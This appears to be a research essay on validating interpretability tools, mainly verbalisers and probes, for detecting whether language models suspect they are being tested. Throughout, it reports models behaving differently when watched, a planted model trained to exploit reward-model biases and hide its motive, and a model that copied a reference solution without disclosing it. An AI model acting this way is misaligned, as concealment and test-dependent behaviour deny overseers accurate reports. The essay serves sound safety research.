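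The right unit to count depends on the decision. If a company runs a probe as a filter on one fixed model, it can count conversations and collect thousands of them. But a company that wants to know whether its auditing method will expose a dangerous model has to count models, and in that case the premise is largely correct.

### The record in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic describes its use of interpretability tools in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Three cards from 2026 show how quickly the methods change.

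| | April, Mythos Preview | June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What flagged transcripts for study | Sparse autoencoder features, on a sample of training transcripts | Probes, on every transcript for most of post-training, plus other sources | Monitoring of behaviour |
| Main tools for reading internal states | Sparse autoencoder, verbaliser, and directions for emotions and personality traits | Verbaliser | Verbaliser |
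| Steering experiments | Yes | Yes | No separate section |

The verbaliser is the only tool central to all three. It also appears in Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, for a total of five releases. Even if it had been right about the main question all five times, the upper bound on its error rate would be 45%.

The method also changed across the five releases, so they are not five trials of the same method. By June, Anthropic had handed much of the reading to an investigator, a Claude model that uses the verbaliser to search a transcript for places where the internal states seem to contradict the stated reasoning. In September, Anthropic used a similar set-up but took every activation from an early snapshot of the model rather than the released version.

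Even figures for the same property are hard to compare. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as evaluation-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read one token at the start of each of the model's turns and counted turns rather than transcripts. It flagged 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, from 465 coding transcripts.

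The counting rule could explain the second figure's large apparent improvement. If errors on different tokens were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per token would be enough to flag 4% of transcripts under the first rule. The 2,700 turns are also clustered, so at a within-cluster correlation of 0.5 they provide about as much information as 790 independent turns.

### Whether anyone learned the right answer

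A longer record of uses would give an error rate only if someone also checked which readings were correct. Nobody has done this for most of the published examples.

| What the verbaliser's descriptions suggested | What people could check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 took a user writing in English for a native Russian speaker | The team later found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | Little, for the purpose of fixing the fault |
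| Opus 4.6 suspected a test in two ordinary coding conversations | Both conversations were about designing evaluations | Whether the model also thought it was being tested |
| Mythos Preview worried about a grader while deleting a test file | Sparse autoencoder features showed awareness of rule-breaking but not of a grader | Which tool was right about the grader |
| Mythos 5 knew that it was inventing the description of an image | The conversation contained no image | Whether the model knew this |
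| Mythos 5.1 treated a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise | Much later, its written reasoning briefly considered whether the scenario was a role-play or a test | Whether it thought so at the time of the readings |

The Russian case is the best of these. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt gave a plausible clue. This led the team to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found data that matched. The case is a success, but calculating a success rate also requires a count of the hypotheses that led nowhere, which the paper does not give.

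In the image case, people confirmed a fact about the conversation, but the verbaliser's output also included a claim about the model's knowledge, which is easy to confuse with that fact. A verbaliser that described every false statement as a deliberate invention would look just as accurate in this example. Anthropic warns that it does not treat these descriptions as reliable readouts of a model's thoughts.

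The way Anthropic selects transcripts creates another gap. In June and September, the investigator read transcripts that something else had already flagged as concerning. That is a sensible use of an expensive tool, but it doesn't show how often the tool would flag harmless transcripts or how many bad ones never reached it.

Newborn screening has much better feedback but still has part of this problem. The laboratory that He and colleagues describe tested 16,207 babies, of whom 1,423 had an abnormal first result. The hospital retested 1,311 of them, and 33 had a second abnormal result. Genetic and other tests confirmed a disease in eight. The laboratory therefore knows that about one in 178 babies with an abnormal first result had a confirmed disease, compared with about one in four of those with a second abnormal result.

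The follow-up covered only babies who had tested positive, so it does not measure how many of the 14,784 who tested negative were affected. Even if none were, with only eight detected cases the upper bound on the share of cases the test misses would be 31%. Hospitals can expect to discover some missed cases when a child falls ill, but if an interpretability tool misses a suspicion that a model does not state, there may never be a visible consequence.

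Models sometimes say outright that they suspect a test, and developers can use those transcripts as positive controls. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion in more transcripts than the verbaliser flagged. The 50 random tokens the verbaliser read usually missed the relevant passage in a response several thousand tokens long. But even at tokens right next to the statement, its descriptions gave no sign that the model suspected a test, so reading more tokens might not solve the problem.

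### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know the right answer from the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 based on the blind auditing game. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases reward models supposedly share. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so.

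An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the place of human teams. It could question the model and, depending on the condition, use a verbaliser, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models, not just that it had the chocolate habit.

Agents with the verbaliser could succeed without any access to the training data. Typically, a successful agent prompted the model to show one of its habits, read the verbaliser's descriptions and found a mention of known reward-model biases. The verbaliser also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where a query for "reward model" returned the invented documents almost at once. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition.

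The benchmark gives useful evidence about which tools helped on this model, but like the original game, it does not give an error rate for audits. It is close to a single trial for predicting success on another model. The agent also had instructions to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, so it never had to decide whether the model was misaligned.

The choice of layer mattered too. The researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalisers trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

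The scoring may also be biased. A Claude model graded the reports with an existing rubric, to which the researchers added a clause so that evidence from model internals would count. They had a fair reason, having found that the old rubric gave such evidence too little credit, but the change favours the tools under test. They then adjusted the rubric until the grader matched their own judgement on 22 reports, and froze it. Agreement on those reports is therefore not an independent check.

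Larger collections of planted models would help, provided that the models differ enough. If a developer planted 15 behaviours in four ways each, it would have 60 models. With a correlation of 0.5 between models that share a behaviour, these would be worth

60 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 24

independent models, and a perfect record would leave a bound of about 12%. To get below 5% with no failures, the developer would need at least 59 independent ones, plus a similar number of innocent models to measure false accusations.

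It is also doubtful that planted models behave like models that go wrong by themselves. The Haiku model had read documents that named its secret and explained it in plain English, and the verbaliser's descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. A model that gradually learned to please its graders during ordinary training might have no such phrase for what it was doing, and a verbaliser's descriptions of it might contain nothing comparable.

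Planted faults could also be harder to detect than natural ones. The researchers trained the Haiku model to conceal its motive, but many natural faults involve no concealment. Opus 4.6, for example, was not hiding its assumption that the user was Russian. A commutability test could show whether planted cases are representative, but it needs confirmed natural cases, and the language-switching fault is one of the few available. When a model has a fault like this, its developers could keep the affected checkpoint to try later tools on.

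### Probes on live traffic

Ordinary use provides far more test cases than any collection of planted models. Nearly all conversations are innocent, so a developer can estimate a probe's false-alarm rate from the share it flags. Reviewers can read the flagged conversations and exclude the few real cases.

Missed cases are much harder to count. Suppose a million conversations include ten real cases of deception, and a probe catches eight of them and gives false alarms on 1% of the conversations without deception. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 flagged conversations to find the eight. To look for the other two, they could read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 300 and found no deception, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed cases would be about 1%, which still allows for about 9,900 among the roughly 990,000 unflagged conversations.

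Review can also make a probe seem more accurate than it is, if the developer records every useful flag as a correct reading. During the training of Mythos 5, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution from the project's history without disclosing it. Anthropic had not expected this. The flag was useful because the model had cheated, but it is no evidence that the model was bored.

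Live traffic can reveal drift well. Laboratories with few samples use their patients' results for this purpose. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* (Lukić and Ignjatović, 2022) describes a laboratory in Belgrade that runs at most 30 to 150 tests a day for each of ten substances. Its software averages the most recent patients' results and updates the average with each new one. If the analyser starts to read too high, the average rises. This method uses no control material, and patients' samples have no commutability problem.

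In simulations, a moving average of ten albumin results typically revealed a medically important error within seven patients, and within 19 at worst. For creatinine, an upward error could go unnoticed for as many as 360 results, or three days' work. The laboratory therefore plans to combine the two methods. Staff measure three control samples every morning for all ten substances. The moving average replaces the end-of-day control for six of them, and staff keep both for the other four.

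A developer could track a probe's average score over each thousand conversations in the same way. The average might also move because a new group of users had arrived, even if the probe was still working properly. To check for this, the developer could run the probe on a few hundred stored texts as well, since their scores should change only if the model or the probe has changed.

Thirty tests a day is still a lot compared with the number of audits a new model gets. When doctors order a test only a few times a month, laboratories often save the samples and run them together with fresh controls, or send them to a specialist laboratory that serves many hospitals. Ćelap and colleagues also allow laboratories that run controls less than daily to re-estimate their uncertainty every twelve months, rather than every six as laboratories with daily controls do.

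Both practices would suit interpretability. An auditor could run the same set of known cases at every audit, so even one audit a quarter would add a hundred or so control readings to the record. An outside evaluator that audited models for several companies would see more models in a year than any one company does. It would need access to the models' activations, and the companies would have to tell it when a later discovery proved a reading right or wrong.

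### Uncertainty judged from other evidence

In measurement science, some sources of uncertainty can be evaluated without repeated measurements. The GUM, the international guide to measurement uncertainty, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. In a Type A evaluation, the laboratory calculates the uncertainty statistically from repeated measurements. In a Type B evaluation, it uses other information, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification, earlier data or knowledge of how the instrument works.

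For example, a manufacturer may guarantee that a flask holds 100 millilitres to within 0.1. If a chemist knows nothing more, the usual assumption is that every volume in that range is equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of

0.1 / √3 ≈ 0.058 millilitres.

If repeated fillings also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chemist combines the two as √(0.058² + 0.05²), or about 0.076. The manufacturer, rather than the chemist, has measured how flasks of this type differ from one another.

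Developers could treat evidence from earlier models similarly. In Duan's experiments, the share of harmful prompts that a harmfulness probe caught typically fell by 10 percentage points after a model update. If a developer's probe caught 80% on the previous version and the developer has no time to test it on the new one, planning on about 70% and stating a wide range around it would be more honest than repeating the old figure.

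Trials on earlier models can also count, but with less weight. Suppose a tool made no errors in 40 trials on older models and none in ten on the new one. Weighting all 50 equally gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the error rate. Counting each old trial as half a trial gives a total of 30 and a bound of 9.5%, and ignoring the old trials gives 26%. The weight is a matter of judgement, so the developer should state it and show how the bound changes with it.

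Verbalisers' descriptions are another source of evidence because they contain many claims about the text itself, which anyone can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions. They now rely more on recurring themes when they read descriptions of a model's thinking. This is a reasonable Type B argument, but they tested the rule only on claims about the input. A verbaliser could repeat the same false claim about a motive at every token because the situation resembles one in which that motive is common.

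A chemist can assume a narrow range for a flask's volume because the flask's physical size limits how much it can hold. For a tool that reads a model's unspoken intentions, the error rate could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%. Treating every value in that range as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of 29 percentage points, but this figure reflects only a lack of knowledge about the error rate.

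Laboratories have trouble with Type B evidence too. Ćelap and colleagues complain that manufacturers often do not state the uncertainty of each calibrator batch, and that only a few express it relative to the highest available standard. Their working group therefore recommended that laboratories rely mainly on their own control results, collected over months.

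## Which parts of validation still apply to interpretability tools

Validation consists of many checks, and the four differences between laboratories and interpretability research affect some more than others. Developers can carry out some checks exactly as a laboratory would. Others need a new definition first, and a few are currently impossible for many targets.

Evaluation awareness is a good case for working out which parts of validation still apply, because developers want to measure it and nobody can look up the right answer. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, which would make it look safer than it is. This suspicion is hard to detect when the model does not state it. How far to trust a verbaliser's descriptions of such suspicion depends partly on how the verbaliser learned to write them.

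### How a verbaliser learns to describe activations

A verbaliser and its reconstructor together form a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both from copies of the model they are studying and leave the original unchanged. Training repeats four steps.

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record an activation h from one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
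3. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing h or the text, and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Both networks adjust to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor does this by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

False details can persist through this training because the reconstructor adapts to them. If the verbaliser wrote "mentions King Jungjong" for every text about Korean history, the reconstructor would learn that the phrase stands for Korean history in general, and the pair could still score well. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

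*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this gap on one publicly released verbaliser, using its reconstructor as the judge. The verbaliser's description of an activation beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent alternatives that differed in a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 cases, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points and the 95% range runs from about 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

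The judge had an advantage over any human auditor because it could compare each candidate with the real activation. But Denamganaï counted the verbaliser's own description as the true one. If that description already contained false details, the test was less clear-cut than it looks.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took a released verbaliser for Qwen 2.5 7B and changed the specific claims in its descriptions one at a time. The descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That share is a lower bound because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the test missed three quarters of the claims that mattered, the true share would be under 10%, so the score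 mostly reflected the gist of the descriptions.

The false details can be quite specific. For the couplet about the carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training improved the score, so a better score did not mean truer descriptions. The score does have some relation to truth, since removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but that difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

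Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that the same fault could affect claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check than quotations. One such claim is that the model suspects it is being tested.

### Checking the readings without a right answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their readings of Claude Opus 4.6 by changing things that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. After each change, they counted the transcripts in which any of 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

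The readings flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never expressed suspicion. According to Anthropic, the share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations. The readings clearly separate evaluations from ordinary use, but so would a tool that only recognised the style of benchmark questions. The rate was also low on a harder control, real traffic that contained harmful requests or attempts to get round the model's safeguards, so alarming subject matter alone is probably not enough to produce a flag.

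For 11 evaluations, the team had Claude rewrite the prompts to sound more realistic. One chemistry question originally gave measurements of an unknown compound and four possible answers. In the new version, a user has just made the compound in a laboratory and wants help identifying it. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. Since the task did not change, the fall cannot be due to the subject matter, but it could be due to removing the phrases that make a question look like an exam.

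The team also steered the model by taking the difference between its activations on prompts that announce a test and on matched prompts that do not, and adding that difference to its activations during six evaluations. Flags became more common on all six, and less common when the team subtracted the difference instead. The verbaliser evidently responds to the added difference, but a naturally arising suspicion of being tested might look different in the activations.

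All of these results fit the claim that the verbaliser detects suspicion, but they also fit a more mundane explanation, in which the activation records that the text resembles a test and the model draws no conclusion from it. The verbaliser might also reconstruct the text from the activation and draw the conclusion itself. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this shortcut to be severe and common in existing verbalisers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that their verbaliser is less prone to it because it receives one activation, not the whole transcript, but they do not claim to have ruled it out. They recommend using the readings to compare evaluations. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

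### The measurements on Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a similar method on Mythos Preview. Its researchers first removed audit transcripts in which the scenario or instructions mentioned testing or monitoring. In the remaining transcripts, 7.6% of the model's turns showed stated or unstated evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed none. In internal use, 0.3% of turns (7 of about 2,700) showed evaluation awareness.

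The rate in audits was therefore almost 30 times as high. This is good evidence that the readings distinguish audits from internal use, but weaker evidence that testing caused the difference. The audits included dramatic situations, such as an impending shutdown, while the internal transcripts were coding sessions. Anthropic warns that real high-stakes conversations might produce more false readings than its coding sessions did.

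*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial web summary, breaks down the 7.6%. The verbaliser alone indicated awareness in 6.5% of turns, the model's statements alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. The verbaliser therefore detected suspicion in about 27% (0.3/1.1) of the turns in which the model stated it. That is four times its overall rate of 6.8%, which suggests that stated and detected suspicion are related, but it still missed nearly three quarters of the stated cases. Timing may be part of the reason, since the verbaliser read only one token at the start of each turn and the suspicion may have arisen later.

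Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that did or did not describe the situation as a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's readings. Anthropic places more trust in transcripts that both tools flagged, and prints four of them. In one, the model plays a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refuses to buy enriched uranium. However, the probe flagged any transcript that scored in its top 5%. Even if the two tools were unrelated, the probe would flag about 5% of the transcripts that the verbaliser flagged, so a few examples prove little without the total number that both flagged.

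A further experiment tested whether awareness affects behaviour. In an early version of the model, the researchers suppressed directions associated with testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. The model voiced suspicion less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse. This supports a causal role for those directions but does not validate the verbaliser's descriptions, because the researchers derived the directions from pairs of prompts, not from the verbaliser.

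### Agreement and separation

Psychologists have no reference value for anxiety either, so they study how different measurements relate to each other. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske required that different methods of measuring one trait, such as a questionnaire and a clinician's rating, agree, and that measurements of different traits not be strongly correlated, even when they come from the same method. If a questionnaire's anxiety score rises and falls with its shyness score, the questionnaire may mostly be measuring how readily people tick "yes".

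The same reasoning works for a verbaliser and a probe if each measures both suspicion of being tested and alarm at a harmful request. The correlations below are invented.

| Pair of readings | Reassuring pattern | Worrying pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion by verbaliser, suspicion by probe | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Suspicion by verbaliser, alarm by verbaliser | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Suspicion by verbaliser, alarm by probe | 0.10 | 0.15 |

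In the worrying pattern, the verbaliser's two readings correlate more strongly with each other than its suspicion reading does with the probe's. The verbaliser is most likely responding to something both situations share, such as drama, and describing it in different words.

The weak correlation on Mythos Preview looks more like the worrying column, but noise could also have caused it. Random error lowers a correlation according to the formula

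observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two methods, meaning how well each correlates with a repetition of itself. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, researchers will observe only 0.4. A team therefore has to measure repeatability before it can interpret disagreement. With a verbaliser this is easy, because it chooses its words partly at random and describes the same activation differently each time.

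Separation is particularly important for evaluation awareness because several other states resemble it. A model may recognise that a scenario is fictional, notice that a user is manipulating it, or think about how someone will grade its work, all without suspecting a safety test. The descriptions in Anthropic's examples sometimes blend these states. For example, a description from a conversation about consciousness mentions a "sophisticated manipulation test".

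Agreement between methods is most informative when they have different weaknesses. A verbaliser and a probe read the same activations, and both may respond to exam-like wording. A more independent method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model might answer dishonestly, or might work out the answer only when asked. The verbaliser doesn't share these weaknesses, so agreement between it and the model's answers would be stronger evidence. Even then, the team would know only that the tools measure something consistent and distinct, and would still have no unit for suspicion and no estimate of bias.

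### A verdict on each part

| Part of validation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, limits set in advance, written procedure | Applies unchanged | The team can decide and record these itself |
| Positive and negative controls | Applies unchanged | Some cases have a known answer by construction |
| Repeatability, repeat analysis of real samples | Applies unchanged | The team compares the tool with itself |
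| Interference | Applies unchanged | The team changes something irrelevant and compares readings |
| Range of valid use | Needs redefining | Models, layers, texts and types of claim replace concentrations |
| Stability | Needs redefining | Stored activations do not decay, but models and wording change |
| Parallelism | Needs redefining | Graded changes to a prompt or activation replace dilution |
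| Partial validation | Needs redefining | A model update triggers it, as well as a change of method |
| Outside assessment | Needs redefining | Outsiders supply transcripts or models instead of serum |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Depends on the target | They require labels that do not come from the tool |
| Calibration, accuracy and bias | Unavailable for many targets | Nobody knows the true amount |
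| Traceability | Unavailable for many targets | There is no higher standard to link results to |
| Long-run control limits, error rates for the next model | Unavailable for most audits | Too few models, and each new one may differ |

### Checks that apply unchanged

Whether the verbaliser is good enough can depend on its stated purpose. One developer may want to find the evaluations that look most artificial and rewrite them. The verbaliser then only has to rank evaluations, so it does little harm if it misses the same share of suspicions on each. Another developer may want to show that a model behaved well without suspecting a test. The verbaliser then has to detect almost every suspicion, so a tool that misses most of the suspicions the model states is unfit for this purpose.

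The written procedure should fix the layer, the tokens, the number of descriptions, the instructions for grading them and the rule for counting a transcript. For choices on which competent analysts could differ, *Explanation Multiplicity* proposes that researchers list the defensible options in advance, run every combination, and report the largest share that supports the same conclusion. With three layers, two ways of choosing tokens, two graders and two counting rules, there are 24 combinations. If one evaluation ranks as the most test-like in 20 of them, the share is 83%, and the claim fails if the team required 90%. The protocol was developed for circuits, but it would suit verbalisers well because nobody has to decide which combination is correct.

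If the verbaliser fails on transcripts in which the model states its suspicion, its negative readings mean little. The same problem arose in OLMo-3, where moral directions scored below random ones. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* describes controls closer to an unstated suspicion, using 12 models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Verbalisers made for the original models named the word at 14 to 27% of positions, so a verbaliser can sometimes report something that a model withholds. However, a word is a simpler target than a suspicion, and a good reader might guess it from the hints alone.

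The two ordinary coding transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged were both about designing evaluations, so interference may explain the flags. Chemists call it cross-reactivity when a test responds to something that only resembles the analyte. A team could measure it by collecting a hundred real conversations about exams, audits and software tests and counting how many are flagged.

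Another kind of interference is a private code, a phrase that means something to the reconstructor that a human reader would not guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly. Denamganaï also found that rewording did little damage. But Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks, where the true content was known exactly. Dingeto detected them by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Developers should therefore check each new verbaliser for private codes.

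### Checks that need a new definition

A laboratory states the range of concentrations over which its method is reliable. For a verbaliser, the equivalent range is a list of models, layers, kinds of text and kinds of claim. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tests a verbaliser on the differences between the activations of models fine-tuned to hide a secret word and those of their originals. The verbaliser recovered the word for most of the models, and further training on such differences helped with models it had not seen. These results extend the range to some fine-tuned models, but only for claims about a hidden word.

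A tool's validated range depends on the kind of claim as much as on the model. Denamganaï distinguishes claims about the input text, claims about what an activation contains, and claims about the model's whole process, such as its plans. Researchers can check only the first kind against a transcript. Good results on those claims do not validate the tool for the other two kinds, just as validating a glucose meter on blood does not validate it for urine.

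Stored activations do not deteriorate, so for a verbaliser stability means that a finding survives changes that should not affect it. Barez and colleagues propose a score for paraphrases:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect) / (average squared effect).

The consistency equals 1 if an intervention has the same effect on every paraphrase of a prompt. If the effects on three paraphrases are 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 0.67 and the average square is 1.67, so the consistency is 1 − 0.67/1.67 = 0.6. A team could apply the same idea to the verbaliser's readings, varying the seed and model version as well as the wording.

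Outside assessment could work even if a developer keeps its model private. An outside body would write pairs of transcripts, some staged and some adapted from real use, and send them to the developer without labels. The developer would run the verbaliser and return the readings for the outside body to score. This would show how well the readings distinguish tests from real use when nobody can tune the method to the answers. It would not show what the model suspected, because the outside body does not know that either.

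### Checks that are unavailable for many targets

Accuracy is available for claims about the input, and for yes-or-no targets with external labels, such as whether a request is harmful. It is unavailable for unstated suspicion. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified illustrates the cost. Epidemiologists correct a test's positive rate for its errors with the formula

true rate = (positive rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

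If the false-alarm rate is 4%, as it is on the ordinary coding transcripts, and the verbaliser catches 90% of suspicions, the true rate is 0.22/0.86, or about 26%. If it catches only 30%, the true rate is 0.22/0.26, or about 85%. If the wording of programming problems causes false alarms 26% of the time, the true rate is zero. The available evidence does not rule out any of these rates.

Traceability does not apply, for the same reason. Suspicion has no unit that a chain of calibrators could lead back to. A team can therefore report that one evaluation had more flags than another under a written procedure, but not that the model was twice as suspicious.

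Users can set long-run control limits for a probe that runs every day on one fixed model, but not for a verbaliser they use in a few audits a year, each on a different model.

### A validation plan for evaluation awareness

Suppose a developer wants to find which of its evaluations the model treats as tests, so that it can make those more realistic. A careful team could follow this plan, in which the numbers are suggestions.

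| Step | What the team does | Can the team complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | States that the readings will rank evaluations for rewriting, and will not clear the model for release | Yes |
| 2. Procedure and limits | Freezes the model version, verbaliser, tokens, grader and counting rule, and sets the pass marks | Yes |
| 3. Controls | Runs 100 prompts that announce a test, 100 matched prompts that do not, and stated suspicions from earlier transcripts | Yes |
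| 4. Repeatability | Draws ten descriptions for each activation and retests after paraphrasing | Yes |
| 5. Interference | Runs real conversations about testing, fiction and dangerous subjects | Yes |
| 6. Text-only comparison | Has another model judge how test-like each transcript looks, without any activations | Yes |
| 7. Realistic rewriting | Has graders compare original and rewritten evaluations without knowing which is which | Yes |
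| 8. Agreement and separation | Compares the verbaliser with a probe and a follow-up question, on suspicion and on neighbouring traits | Partly: the methods may share errors |
| 9. Effect on behaviour | Suppresses the suspected direction, with random directions as a control | Partly: the direction may affect other things too |
| 10. Miss rate | Counts the unstated suspicions that the verbaliser overlooks | No: stated suspicions and secret-word models are substitutes |
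| 11. Amount | Converts readings into a probability that the model suspects a test | No |
| 12. Next model | Carries the error rates over to the next version | No: the team has to repeat steps 3 to 9 |

Step 6 takes little work and could be the most informative. If the text-only model ranks the evaluations in the same order as the verbaliser, the developer doesn't need the verbaliser for this purpose. If the rankings differ, the evaluations they place differently are the ones worth studying, because a resemblance between the text and a test cannot easily explain the difference.

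The plan would be enough for the stated purpose, because the team would lose only some work if it rewrote an evaluation unnecessarily. The plan would not be enough to certify that a model passed its safety tests without suspecting that they were tests, because that claim depends on the miss rate in step 10.

### Three views of what counts as enough evidence

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a tool needs before others rely on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* requires claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In its example, a translation model renders "the doctor" as masculine in Spanish, and one neuron is active whenever it does. If every doctor in the data is a man, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". Researchers can find out which only by testing cases where just one of the two applies, such as a female doctor.

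Suspicion and test-like wording pose the same problem, and so far they have mostly appeared together. The comparisons by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were falsifiable, since the readings could have moved the wrong way. There is less evidence that the readings predict behaviour. Mythos Preview had especially high rates of unstated awareness in some audit scenarios, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference between its alignment scores on those scenarios and on others. The scenarios differed in many other ways, so this does not refute the readings. But if suspicion makes models behave better, someone should eventually be able to predict behaviour from it.

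*Position* focuses on causal claims and argues that a good validation score does not establish them. In one study it cites, researchers altered a direction in a model's activations and got the behaviour they expected, which seemed to confirm the direction's role, but altering a perpendicular direction had the same effect. *Position* recommends that authors say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. Two people coded 30 papers from their abstracts and other basic details and found none with a section on such assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers gave a validation score instead, depending on how strictly one counts.

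*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a similar problem. Language models rated 186 interpretability claims, and four of the models judged that between 34% and 51% of the claims went further than the method allowed. The raters agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

For evaluation awareness, this view separates an association from a causal claim. There is good evidence for the association, which is that the descriptions mention tests more often during tests. The causal claim is that the model behaved well because it suspected a test, and Anthropic's suppression experiment supports it only if suppressing those directions changes suspicion and nothing else. If suppression also makes the model less cautious in general, cooperation with misuse would rise for a reason other than reduced suspicion. Random directions are a useful control for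 the disturbance that any steering causes, but not for a general loss of caution.

A more practical school judges tools by whether they help with a task. Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic interpretability", organised around proxy tasks for safety, as one of six orientations in the field. They also define suitable measures, such as how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without one. The auditing benchmark applies this kind of test. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditing agents found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with a verbaliser and less than 3% without one. This result would hold even if half the sentences in the verbaliser's descriptions were false, because the graders scored the final reports against a known answer.

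This is a strong argument for testing usefulness, because such a test doesn't need the missing reference value, but it works only where someone eventually learns the answer. It is also easy to mistake a convincing explanation for a useful one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that in high-stakes decisions, users can act on an explanation only if it fits their existing concepts, and notes that studies of non-experts often measure whether explanations seem coherent and reasonable. A verbaliser's false claims would do well on that measure because they are fluent and usually on topic.

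The right standard depends on how the reading is used. When auditors use a description as a lead and then search the training data, as they did for the replies in Russian, usefulness is enough, because the search exposes a wrong lead and the mistake only wastes time. A published comparison of awareness across evaluations should make falsifiable and reproducible claims. A developer who says that suspicion did or did not cause a model's good behaviour should do the same and also state the causal assumptions. The standard should be highest when a negative reading helps to clear a model for release. There may be no later search to expose a mistake, so past usefulness on other tasks is a poor substitute for a known miss rate.
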